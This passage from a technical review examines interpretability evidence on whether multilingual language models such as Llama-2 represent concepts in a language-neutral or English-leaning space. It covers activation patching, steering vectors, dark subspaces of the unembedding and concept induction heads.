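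A successful patch could transfer the meaning of the passage, the output language or both. To tell these apart, the researchers compared four kinds of donor, meaning the vector that they copied or added. The table gives the resulting gain in chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation overlaps with a reference, here the English one:

| Donor | How it is made | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
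|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | State from the successful prompt for the same passage | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | State from the successful prompt for a different passage | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | Average of the successful states, rescaled to their usual length | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | Average successful state minus average failing state, added to the existing state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

A donor from a different passage works as well as one from the same passage. The model still translates the passage in its own prompt, but now into English. This resembles the "limone" result in that the copied state supplies a language and later layers take the content from the prompt. Adding the mean difference has the same effect, even though it leaves the existing state in place and is the same vector for every passage, so the switch works by addition.

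Content transfers one layer later, at layer 17. For pairs of prompts with the same output language, the matched donor scored only 0.43 points higher than the shuffled one at layer 16 but 4.43 points higher at layer 17, where the wrong passage made the translation worse. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with matched donors rose from 22 percent at layer 16 to 71 percent at layer 17, while accuracy with shuffled donors stayed around 26 percent, close to chance with four options.

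The Belebele result may not show that concepts transfer, because the model answers with one of the letters A to D and the donor could be transferring only the chosen letter. The translation result doesn't have this problem, although its effect is smaller.

Patches switched the output to languages other than English less often, and most of these switches began only at layers 22 to 24. At best, 44 percent of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese, 12 percent from Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, to Swedish, and 8 percent from Ukrainian to Russian. Qian and Scherrer conclude that the model settles on a specific target language around layer 24. The logit lens results support this, since Cyrillic and Chinese characters also gain probability from that layer. For closely related languages, though, the conclusion is based on few successful patches.

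The researchers found the same order in two other models:

| Model | English switch | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, 34 layers | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 layers | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The layer numbers depend on the experiment as well as the model. Content arrives at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B here, but *Separating Syntax from Language* puts it at layer 19 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. In Llama-2-7B, a patch could impose Italian from layer 12, long before the language seems to be fixed in the newer models. The studies use different models, prompts and text lengths, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

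### Is the English bias a separate signal?

Wendler and colleagues proposed that "flower" appears because the concepts themselves lie closer to English words. These results suggest that the concept could instead be language-neutral, and that the model could add a separate signal for English to the same state.

A small example shows how hard it is to tell from a single state whether a concept itself leans towards English or is neutral with an English signal added. Each vector has two coordinates, the first for language and the second for the concept. "Flower" has the output vector (1, 1) and 花 has (−1, 1), while "book" has (1, −1) and 书 has (−1, −1). A neutral flower concept is (0, 3), which gives "flower" and 花 the same logit of 3. Adding an English signal of (2, 0) produces (2, 3), which changes the logits to 5 for "flower" and 1 for 花 and gives "flower" 98 percent of the probability. A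 concept that itself leaned towards English could also be (2, 3), and the logit lens would give the same reading.

The order of events in Gemma matters because only a separate language signal can be present without the concept. At layer 16, a donor can make the model write in English while contributing nothing about the passage, so a language signal can exist separately from content.

This signal doesn't necessarily produce "flower" in a prompt that asks for Chinese. The effective donors all came from prompts that asked for English, so they may have transferred an instruction to write English, just as the donors in the Llama-2 experiment transferred an instruction to write Italian.

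The mean difference subtracts the average for one kind of prompt from the average for the other, which removes whatever the two have in common. If every prompt contained the same default English signal, it would cancel. What remains is something that prompts asking for English have and the others lack or have less of. Qian and Scherrer reasonably call the signal a default because English takes effect much earlier than other languages, but the patch doesn't show that the signal is present when the prompt doesn't ask for English.

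A model can also add languages other than English in this way. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested vectors made from differences between averages in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored above 90 percent at controlling the output language for 19 of 32 languages. An additive language signal is therefore probably a general feature of such models, which makes it less likely to explain a bias towards English by itself.

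Another study suggests that the model may default to English when it has no such signal. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. To find the heads responsible for the output language, they compared normal example translations with ones that mixed several target languages. To find the heads responsible for preserving meaning, they used examples in the right language whose sentences did not match. The two groups overlapped very little.

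Switching off the 1 percent of Gemma-3-12B's heads most important for language left the model unable to keep to the target language when translating from English, but it still wrote English when translating into English. So the model seems to need these heads to override a default of English, but not to write English. This result fits a default that comes from elsewhere in the model, such as the output layer or the concepts themselves, at least as well as it fits a dedicated English signal.

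### Can a language signal act before it can be decoded?

In Gemma-3-4B, a signal seems to have an effect before the logit lens can detect it. The switch to English works at layer 16, but English-only words, such as "the", have only 0.012 of the lens's probability at that layer and peak at 0.47 at layer 22.

Qian and Scherrer instead see the lens results as confirming the patching results, because the probability of Latin-script tokens also begins to rise at layer 16. It goes from about 0.50 to 0.56 at that layer and reaches 0.94 by layer 19. On their reading, both methods detect a default to English and other major languages in Latin script.

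The gap between layers 16 and 22 can't settle the question, because the two figures come from different states. The lens readings come from prompts that ask for a translation from English into Nynorsk. The donors that cause the switch come from prompts that ask for English, and they may decode to English much more strongly at layer 16. The lens count also covers only function words, so a state that decodes to "flower" wouldn't be counted. Some of the probability at layer 22 could also belong to words the model had just read, because the source text was English.

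A fair test would apply the lens to the donors at layers 15 to 17 and to the states produced by adding the mean difference. If these states switched the output language but showed no preference for English tokens, the signal would act before it could be decoded.

The evidence from Llama-2-7B is better, although it comes from two separate studies. A patch at layers 12 to 15 changes the language of the answer from Chinese to Italian, yet the logit lens at those layers still spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. The state therefore contains information that determines the output language, but the lens doesn't turn that information into a confident prediction. The state could still favour Italian tokens slightly, since nobody appears to have measured their total probability there.

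This is what one would expect of an instruction, because "Answer in Italian" has to influence later layers but can do so without making any particular Italian word likely. The finding also means that at least one kind of information in the middle layers is useful to the model before it shows up clearly in the output vocabulary.

### Why English steering vectors work better

The strongest case against a neutral concept space comes from experiments that add steering vectors to hidden states. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar used 72 words in five languages. They calculated a vector for a topic, such as animals, from sentences in one language. They then added it, along with a vector for the desired output language, while the model was writing in another language. They counted an attempt as successful if the text contained the chosen word and stayed coherent.

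In the four models that Schut, Gal and Farquhar tested, English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors calculated in the output language. They argue that vectors from all languages should work about equally well in a truly universal space, and conclude that the models' space is centred on English.

The argument assumes that each language provides an equally good estimate of the concept, which is unlikely because the models were trained on far more English than Dutch. Suppose a vector calculated from sentences in one language is the shared concept plus an error, and the error is smaller for English because the model processes English sentences better. English vectors would then work best even if the concept itself had no connection to English. Averaging over languages helps, which suggests that such errors exist.

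In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared each language's own steering vector with the average of the other languages' vectors. They tested metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in four models and six languages. The average did as well or better in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and language. When they removed the part of a language's own vector that pointed along this average, the remainder was less effective in all 24.

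A language also did not have to be prominent in training to provide useful vectors. In Qwen3-8B, vectors from Bengali increased figurative language in other languages by 18.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 points for vectors from German. Yet vectors from other languages had no positive effect on Bengali text. A language can therefore supply effective vectors even when the model is hard to steer in that language, so a test that varies only the source language or only the target language can be misleading.

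These results weaken, but don't refute, the inference that the model works in an English space because English vectors perform better. Figurative style is not a concept like "flower", and the researchers compared figurative sentences with image captions, so the vectors could also reflect genre.

Other results in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* support a mixed picture. The topic vectors had fairly high cosine similarities across languages but also contained a part specific to each language. The researchers also blended the states for the same question about a capital city in two languages. The answers generally remained as accurate as in the original languages and only their language changed, as one would expect if a state is roughly the sum of a fact and a language. The blends most often produced English.

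Much of the disagreement comes from what "universal" means. A space can be shared, in that "Buch" and 书 map to the same place, and still be closer to one language's words than to another's. The averaging experiments support a shared space. The English steering results count against one that is equally close to German, Chinese and English, to the extent that differences in the quality of the vectors don't explain them. Wendler and colleagues proposed a space that is shared but closer to English, which is compatible with both sets of results.

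Schut, Gal and Farquhar suggest two further ways to reconcile the findings. A model may contain a shared representation that it doesn't use when generating text, or the results may depend on the task, since choosing one correct word differs from continuing an open-ended sentence. In open-ended sentences, nouns and verbs often decoded to English first, but words such as "the" and "of" did so less often.

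### Language-neutral does not mean outside the output geometry

Even a language-neutral concept could lie entirely in directions that the unembedding uses to compute logits. Suppose "flower" has the output vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 花 has (−0.8, 0.6, 0). The direction (0, 1, 0) lies in the plane of these two vectors and has a cosine of 0.6 with both, so it favours neither language. The third coordinate affects neither word's logit, but the model could use it to encode that the answer should be in Chinese. That information would be specific to one language and outside the output geometry.

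Patching can't distinguish these cases because it moves the whole state. When a state for "book" replaces one for "lemon", it includes any part that points towards the output vectors for "book", "libro" or 书, as well as everything that points elsewhere. A successful patch shows that the concept is somewhere in the copied state, but doesn't show which part contains it.

Averaging doesn't solve this problem either, and could increase the share of the state that points towards words. Suppose a component that is the same in all five languages makes up a tenth of each state's squared length, and the rest is unrelated from one prompt to the next. Averaging five states leaves the common component unchanged but reduces the rest from 0.9 to 0.18 of the original squared length, so the common component now makes up 36 percent of the total. Its share would grow in the same way whether it was an abstract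 concept or a component along the output vector for "book". Dumas and colleagues did not report the token energy of their averaged states, which would have shown whether they point more or less strongly towards the vocabulary than the originals.

The averaged concepts in these experiments came from the position of the word to be translated, where the model's immediate task is to predict what follows that word in the prompt. Wendler and colleagues measured the last position of the prompt, which receives the concept later, perhaps in a different form. They therefore did not measure the energy of the states that best support a language-neutral concept.

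Lasnier and colleagues came closer to the geometric question by applying the unembedding to their steering vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the vectors for the output language mostly decoded to recognisable tokens, such as "French", "Quebec" and "à" for French. The vectors for preserving meaning decoded to an unrelated mixture of scripts, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. In the larger Gemma-3-12B, these meaning vectors worked almost as well when transferred between language pairs.

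The second set of vectors averages over many different sentences, so the content of any one sentence largely disappears. These vectors represent the task of writing something equivalent to the source, not a concept that the model could translate. A list of top tokens also doesn't show how strongly a vector points towards the vocabulary, because even a vector with almost no effect on the logits has top-ranked tokens. The results therefore don't establish that the language signal lies within the output geometry and the meaning signal outside it.

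To locate the concept, a researcher would have to split a state into the part that the unembedding reads strongly and the part that it barely reads, then patch each separately. If the weakly read part alone could turn "lemon" into "book", the concept would be present outside the main output directions. If only the strongly read part could do so, the concept might still be independent of language, but one could infer little about it from the low token energy of the whole state.

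## Experiments on directions the output layer barely reads

Several studies have changed or measured only the directions that contribute least to the logits, rather than copying whole hidden states. None used the word-translation prompts of the Llama-2 study, so they are better evidence about what kinds of information these directions carry than about "flower".

### The dark subspace

The usual definition of directions the output layer barely reads comes from Cancedda's work on Llama-2. It uses the singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix, which gives a set of perpendicular directions for the hidden state and a singular value for each one. The singular value measures how far the logit vector moves when the hidden state moves one unit in that direction.

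For example, suppose hidden states have two coordinates and the vocabulary has four words. The output vectors are (3, 0.1) for "flower", (3, −0.1) for "blossom", (−3, 0.1) for "stone" and (−3, −0.1) for "rock". Moving a hidden state one unit along the first coordinate changes the logits by 3, 3, −3 and −3. The square root of the summed squares is 6, which is the first singular value. Moving the hidden state one unit along the second coordinate changes each logit by only 0.1 up or down, so the second singular value is 0.2.

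Cancedda gave the name "dark subspace", by analogy with dark matter, to the 5 percent of Llama-2's directions with the smallest singular values. In the 7B model, this subspace has 205 of the 4,096 dimensions.

The dark subspace is defined by a sharp cutoff, whereas token energy weights every direction by how much the token vectors spread along it. Two states can therefore have nearly the same energy but very different shares of their squared length in the dark subspace. For example, if the mean cosine between Llama-2's token vectors is 0.05, a random direction has an energy of about 21 percent and 5 percent of its squared length in the dark subspace. A state with 99.8 percent of its squared length in the dark subspace and the rest along the mean token vector would have almost the same energy. So the low energy of Llama-2's middle layers doesn't show how much of each state lies in the dark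 subspace.

Cancedda separately measured the dark part in the 13B model by dividing its length by the length of the rest. Averaged over all tokens, the ratio stayed below 0.75. At 0.75, the dark part would make up 36 percent of the squared length.

Cancedda's experiments suggested that dark directions play a role in the attention sink. An attention head has to divide a fixed total of attention among the positions it can see, so when it has nothing useful to copy, it attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text. In the 13B model, layer 3 writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at that position, and the vector stays there until the last few layers. Heads can therefore attend to the marker without much effect on the prediction. This differs from Cancedda's first guess, which was that models keep information about distant text in dark directions, where it would not interfere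 with the next word.

Removing the dark part of every state after an early layer sharply raised the model's loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token. Swapping the dark parts of two texts at matching positions had no comparable effect. The first position is identical in every text, so the swap left the sink intact while replacing the dark part at every other position. Cancedda concluded that the main function of the dark subspace is to make the sink possible.

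Another test covered directions that the output layer reads weakly but that are not dark. After layer 12 of the 13B model, Cancedda removed the quarter of all directions ranked just before the dark ones. The loss rose from 2.47 to 2.74, which makes the correct token about a quarter less likely on average. These directions evidently carry something useful, but the model still predicts English text fairly well when they are removed at one layer. The test used only English, so it doesn't show whether translation depends on these directions more than English prediction does.

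### Scrambling the dark part of later positions

In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) returned to the idea that Cancedda had set aside. They left the first position unchanged to keep the attention sink working, and disturbed the dark part of the states at all later positions. Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and changed four consecutive layers at a time.

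The first experiment tested copying. The models read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again. Normally, they can predict the repeated tokens almost perfectly. The researchers exchanged dark parts between different sequences at the same position. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell nearly to zero when the exchange started anywhere between layers 4 and 20. Llama's accuracy fell less.

A second experiment used prompts that contradict the model's stored knowledge. In the NQ-Swap and ConflictQA datasets, each question comes with a passage that supports a false answer. One NQ-Swap passage names Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee, while the model would otherwise answer Paul Hogan. The researchers recorded how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher average probability per token than its stored answer. For comparison, they asked yes/no questions without a passage,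 such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. This time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions within each text.

The control shuffled directions from the middle of the spectrum, using as many as it took to do the same damage to the prediction of ordinary text. At layers 20 to 23, this took 2,648 directions in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama, compared with 205 dark ones. The table gives the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer or, for the questions without a passage, the correct one:

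| Model | Test | Unchanged | Middle directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | Facts about cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Facts about cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

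Questions about athletes and celebrities gave similar results to those about cities. In Qwen, shuffling only the 64 darkest directions still lowered the NQ-Swap figure to 0.63. Lengthening the dark part made both models follow the passage more often, at least at moderate strengths, and shortening it made them follow the passage less often.

Qwen seems to have lost access to the passage without gaining better access to its stored knowledge. The researchers also scored a plausible name that was neither in the passage nor the stored answer, and its probability rose about as much as the stored answer's. The score of 0.22 therefore doesn't show that Qwen had gone back to its stored knowledge.

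These results are good evidence that later layers use dark directions, at least in Qwen. The evidence for a contrast between context and stored facts is weaker, because the questions about facts are short and so provide little text to retrieve from and few positions to shuffle. Asking them after an irrelevant passage as long as those in NQ-Swap would be a fairer comparison.

Word meanings also do not seem to lie mainly in dark directions. In most groups of layers, swapping the dark parts between texts left the model's predictions of ordinary text close to normal, and better than those of a much smaller model from the same family. If dark directions held most of the meaning, the swap should have done far more damage. The dark part may instead help attention heads find the right earlier position, while the content they copy lies in other directions. Kuleshova and colleagues suggest a mechanism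 of this kind but do not test it.

This matters for translating "fleur", which depends heavily on context. The model has to find the French word in the prompt and infer from the examples that the answer should be in Chinese. Scrambling the dark directions might therefore prevent it from answering 花 even if the concept of a flower lay entirely in directions that the unembedding reads strongly.

### Dark directions still affect the next word

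Kuleshova and colleagues also used the dark share of a state's length to detect answers that a passage doesn't support. For Llama-2-7B's answers to one set of questions, this score ranked an unsupported answer as more suspect than a supported one 72 percent of the time. Scores based on equally large sets of middle or random directions did no better than chance. The dark share therefore carries information about context in Llama-2 too, but this correlation doesn't show that the model uses that information.

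Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar detector in *HARP* but interpret it more boldly, calling the last 5 percent of directions a "reasoning subspace" and the other 95 percent a semantic one. They trained a classifier on the dark part of the final states in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. On the TriviaQA questions, it ranked a false answer above a true one 92.8 percent of the time.

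The detector's success shows that the dark part contains a good signal of whether the answer is right, but that signal may not be reasoning. The confidence neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found write mainly to directions of this kind. The detector could therefore identify false answers from a record of low confidence that contains none of the steps that led to them.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the dark part has a negligible effect on the output. Xu tested ten models at the final hidden state and found otherwise. Changes in the darkest 5 percent of directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. This average depends on a minority of texts with large effects, and the dark changes had the larger effect in only 47 to 68 percent of texts, depending on the model.

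The four-word vocabulary shows how this can happen. The second coordinate, the dark one, barely moves the logits, but only it distinguishes "flower" from "blossom". At the state (2, 10), their logits are 7 and 5, so "flower" is about 7.4 times as likely. Setting the second coordinate to zero makes the two words equally likely. In real models, Xu measured how much of the difference between two tokens' output vectors lies in the dark subspace. This share was several times the level expected by chance for the two most probable tokens, but below that level for two tokens picked at random.

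A "dark" component is therefore one that the output layer reads weakly across the vocabulary as a whole, but it can still determine which of two plausible words scores higher. This could matter in Llama-2's middle layers, where "flower" and 花 may be the leading candidates. If their output vectors differ partly in dark directions, the dark part of a state could affect which language the logit lens shows. This is only a possibility, because Xu tested neither Llama-2 nor any layer before the last.

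The dark part is also large at the final layer, where no later layers can use it. Kuleshova and colleagues found that its length there is 58 percent of the state's length in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 77 percent in Qwen3-8B, or 34 and 59 percent of the squared length. This fits the low token energy at the last layer of Llama-2-70B. It also means that a large dark part in a middle layer is not, by itself, a sign of abstract thought.

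### Why attention might avoid the output directions

If models do keep some of their work away from the output directions, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) proposes that this protects the prediction from attention. An attention head averages vectors from several positions. If those vectors pointed towards particular next words, averaging them would blend the predictions for different positions. The head can mix vectors at right angles to the output vectors without disturbing the model's next-word prediction.

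Oskin tested this on English models about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768-dimensional states. Five of the nine training runs produced a usable model, and the results are averages over those five.

Each attention or feed-forward block adds a vector to the residual stream. Oskin's first measurement applied the logit lens to this vector and took the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. For attention blocks, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For feed-forward blocks, it stayed near 85 degrees for most of the network, then fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers.

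An angle near 90 degrees doesn't prove that a vector avoids the output directions, because Oskin compared the vector only with the final prediction. Suppose a layer raises the logit of "blossom" by 5 and changes nothing else, and the final logits are 5 for "flower" and zero for every other token. The two lists of scores are at right angles, even though the layer promoted a word. In a multilingual model, a layer that promoted "flower" before the model output 花 could look orthogonal for the same reason. Real synonyms have somewhat similar output vectors, which would reduce the angle, but Oskin's measurement can't tell whether a vector represents an abstract concept or a different word.

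The second experiment is stronger because it changes the model. Oskin rotated the vectors that each attention head averages, either towards the output directions or in a random direction. Rotating them by 10 degrees towards the output directions raised the loss 64 times as much as the random rotation did. The ratio was 84 at 20 degrees but only 16 at 40 degrees, because a rotation that large is harmful in any direction. When each position kept its own rotated vector and the head did no averaging, the ratios at 10 and 20 degrees fell to 1.05 and 1.14. The damage therefore came from mixing positions, as the explanation predicts.

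This shows that mixing in extra output-aligned content is harmful, but the original vectors could still have contained a small, harmless amount of word content. A model also doesn't strictly need to keep its middle layers away from the output. When Oskin trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer towards the final prediction, six of fifteen runs produced usable models with nearly normal quality. In those models, the feed-forward blocks wrote the answer far too strongly and attention wrote almost as strongly against it, so the two mostly cancelled.

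Oskin also examined how the answer reaches the output directions. From layer 8 to layer 11, the best possible rotation explained only 38 percent of the change in the states, and the states' length grew by a factor of 1.74. Most of the answer came from vectors that the last feed-forward blocks added. The rise in token energy over Llama-2's last layers could likewise come from those layers adding a word rather than discarding other information.

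These results may not fully carry over to Llama-2. The 70B model has more than 500 times as many parameters as Oskin's models and was trained on many languages. Oskin's models also tie their input and output embeddings, unlike Llama-2, so their states start out along output token vectors. This could be part of why attention turns away from those directions.

### Counts that the digit vectors barely read

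*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gives a clearer case of a state containing information that the output layer barely reads. Garcia asked models counting questions, such as how many cats a passage mentions. Qwen3-8B picked the right digit in only 13.7 percent of cases, even when Garcia restricted its choice to the digits 1 to 9.

The count was nevertheless in the hidden states. Garcia trained linear probes, each of which predicts the count from the state's position along a single learned direction. They explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the true counts. The learned directions were barely aligned with the output vectors for the number tokens. The average absolute cosine was 0.016, compared with 0.013 for a random direction, and it never exceeded 0.032 at any layer. As a check, Garcia trained a probe for the token that the model was about to predict. Its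 cosines were around 0.1, so the method can detect alignment where it exists.

Even slight alignment with a token vector can decide the prediction, so small cosines alone would not prove that the output layer can't use the count. Garcia's attempted repairs give better evidence. Retraining only the nine output vectors for the digits raised the restricted accuracy to 60.7 percent, but accuracy in free generation was zero because other tokens still outscored the digits.

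Retraining a small part of the attention weights worked better and gave 83.1 percent accuracy in free writing. The direction of the count at layer 2 barely changed, but at the last layer the correct digit rose from a typical rank of about 55,000 in the vocabulary to first place. So the early representation was good enough, and the model needed later layers that could move the count into the directions that the digit vectors read.

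Abstract content can therefore exist in a form that barely affects the scores of the matching output words, as the concept-space proposal requires. But a direction with only a random relation to a few digit vectors isn't necessarily dark, since it may strongly affect the scores of thousands of other tokens. The comparison with "flower" is also limited, because Llama-2 usually translates simple words correctly and its middle states already favour the matching English word, whereas in Qwen3-8B the logit lens ranked the right number first among the number tokens in at most 41.6 percent of cases at the answer position.

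### Heads that copy concepts

In the most relevant experiments on word meanings in Llama-2-7B, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry those meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes two kinds of head that copy earlier text. Token induction heads copy the exact next token, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it has several tokens.

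To find the second kind of head, the researchers placed a word such as "waxwing" after a string of random tokens and then repeated the string. They copied each head's output, just before the word was due to appear again, into a prompt with a different first half. If this raised the probability of the word's second token one step later, the head had probably carried the whole word. For token induction heads, they used random tokens instead of the word and measured the probability of the first of those tokens.

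Disabling the strongest concept heads made Llama-2-7B worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. With the strongest token heads disabled instead, it could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense, and when asked to copy an English sentence, it paraphrased it.

They also copied the outputs of the concept heads from one translation prompt to another. The source prompt was to translate the Spanish word for "child" into Italian, and the target prompt was to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of 80 heads, the model often answered with the Chinese word for "child". Copying a whole state in the later layers would also have changed the output language to Italian. Copying the outputs of another set of heads changed the output language but not the concept.

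This separates concept from output language more precisely than whole-state patching does. But like the averaging experiment, it doesn't rule out that the model carries the English word and translates it later. The researchers expect the shared representations to lean towards English.

In a follow-up, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of these heads to extract meaning from any hidden state. Each head multiplies a state by one matrix that compresses it and another that expands it again. Adding up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads gives a single matrix, which they call a concept lens. They applied it to the states for Athens, Greece and China and calculated

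Athens − Greece + China

The state nearest to the result should be the one for Beijing. For analogies of this kind, the concept lens gave the right word about 80 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the unprocessed states. The same method with token heads worked better for changes of form, such as adding the difference between "coding" and "code" to "dance" to get "dancing".

The term "token subspace" has two meanings. In work on token energy, it refers to the directions where the output token vectors are concentrated. Feucht and colleagues use it for information about how a word is written, which their token heads extract. Their separation of concept from token shows that meaning and spelling occupy partly different directions. It doesn't show that meaning lies outside the directions where the output vectors are concentrated, because those vectors must reflect meaning to some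 extent for the model to choose sensible words.

Neither lens is strictly a subspace, either. Although each head can write to at most 128 dimensions, 80 heads together cover all 4,096. But the analogies worked just as well with only the 256 strongest directions of each lens.

### How far concept directions overlap with the unembedding

No published study appears to have compared those 256 concept directions with Llama-2's unembedding. The closest measurement is in *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026), which examined 17 other models. It took pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as tense, gender or language, and averaged the difference between the two words' final-layer states. It then calculated how the squared length of this average is distributed over the unembedding's directions, from strongest to weakest.

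In all 17 models, the concept directions leaned towards the weak end of the spectrum. But random directions do too, because a few strong directions account for much of the output vectors' squared length. The concepts leaned further towards the weak end than random directions did in only 13 models. The exceptions were Mistral-7B, OLMoE and two sizes of Llama 3.2.

In Qwen3-8B, half of an average concept's squared length lay in directions that together hold less than 0.1 percent of the output vectors' squared length. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the concepts were spread almost exactly like random directions. Kuleshova and colleagues likewise found much stronger effects of dark directions in Qwen than in Llama. So the evidence for content in directions the output layer barely reads is weakest in the family closest to Llama-2.

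Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoders, which break states into simpler components without subtracting one word's vector from another's. These components also tended towards directions that weakly affect the output, but only by amounts within the range for random directions across the models. The result is therefore little evidence that the model has a specific tendency to keep these components from affecting the output.

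In the four models tested, by contrast, the difference between two words' output vectors lay mainly in strong directions. So a model may represent the contrast between "king" and "queen" in one set of directions during its computation and in another when it scores the two words. But if a model's final states are mostly dark, as in Qwen3-8B, the difference between almost any two of them could be mostly dark as well. Comparing concept pairs with unrelated pairs of words would show whether the effect has anything to do with concepts.

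For Llama-2, the missing comparison requires only the model's weights and the published method for finding concept heads. Cancedda projected the weights of Llama-2's attention heads onto the directions of the unembedding and found that the heads varied greatly, with some able to write mainly to the dark subspace. That was a year before anyone identified the concept heads, so it isn't known where they fall in this range. If they wrote in random directions, about 5 percent of the squared length of their output would lie in the dark subspace and about half would lie in the weaker half of the spectrum.

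A much higher share of the concept heads' output in directions the output layer barely reads would support the idea that Llama-2 keeps concepts away from its output words. To test whether the model uses this weakly read part, researchers could repeat the experiment with "child" and copy only the weakly read part or only the strongly read part.
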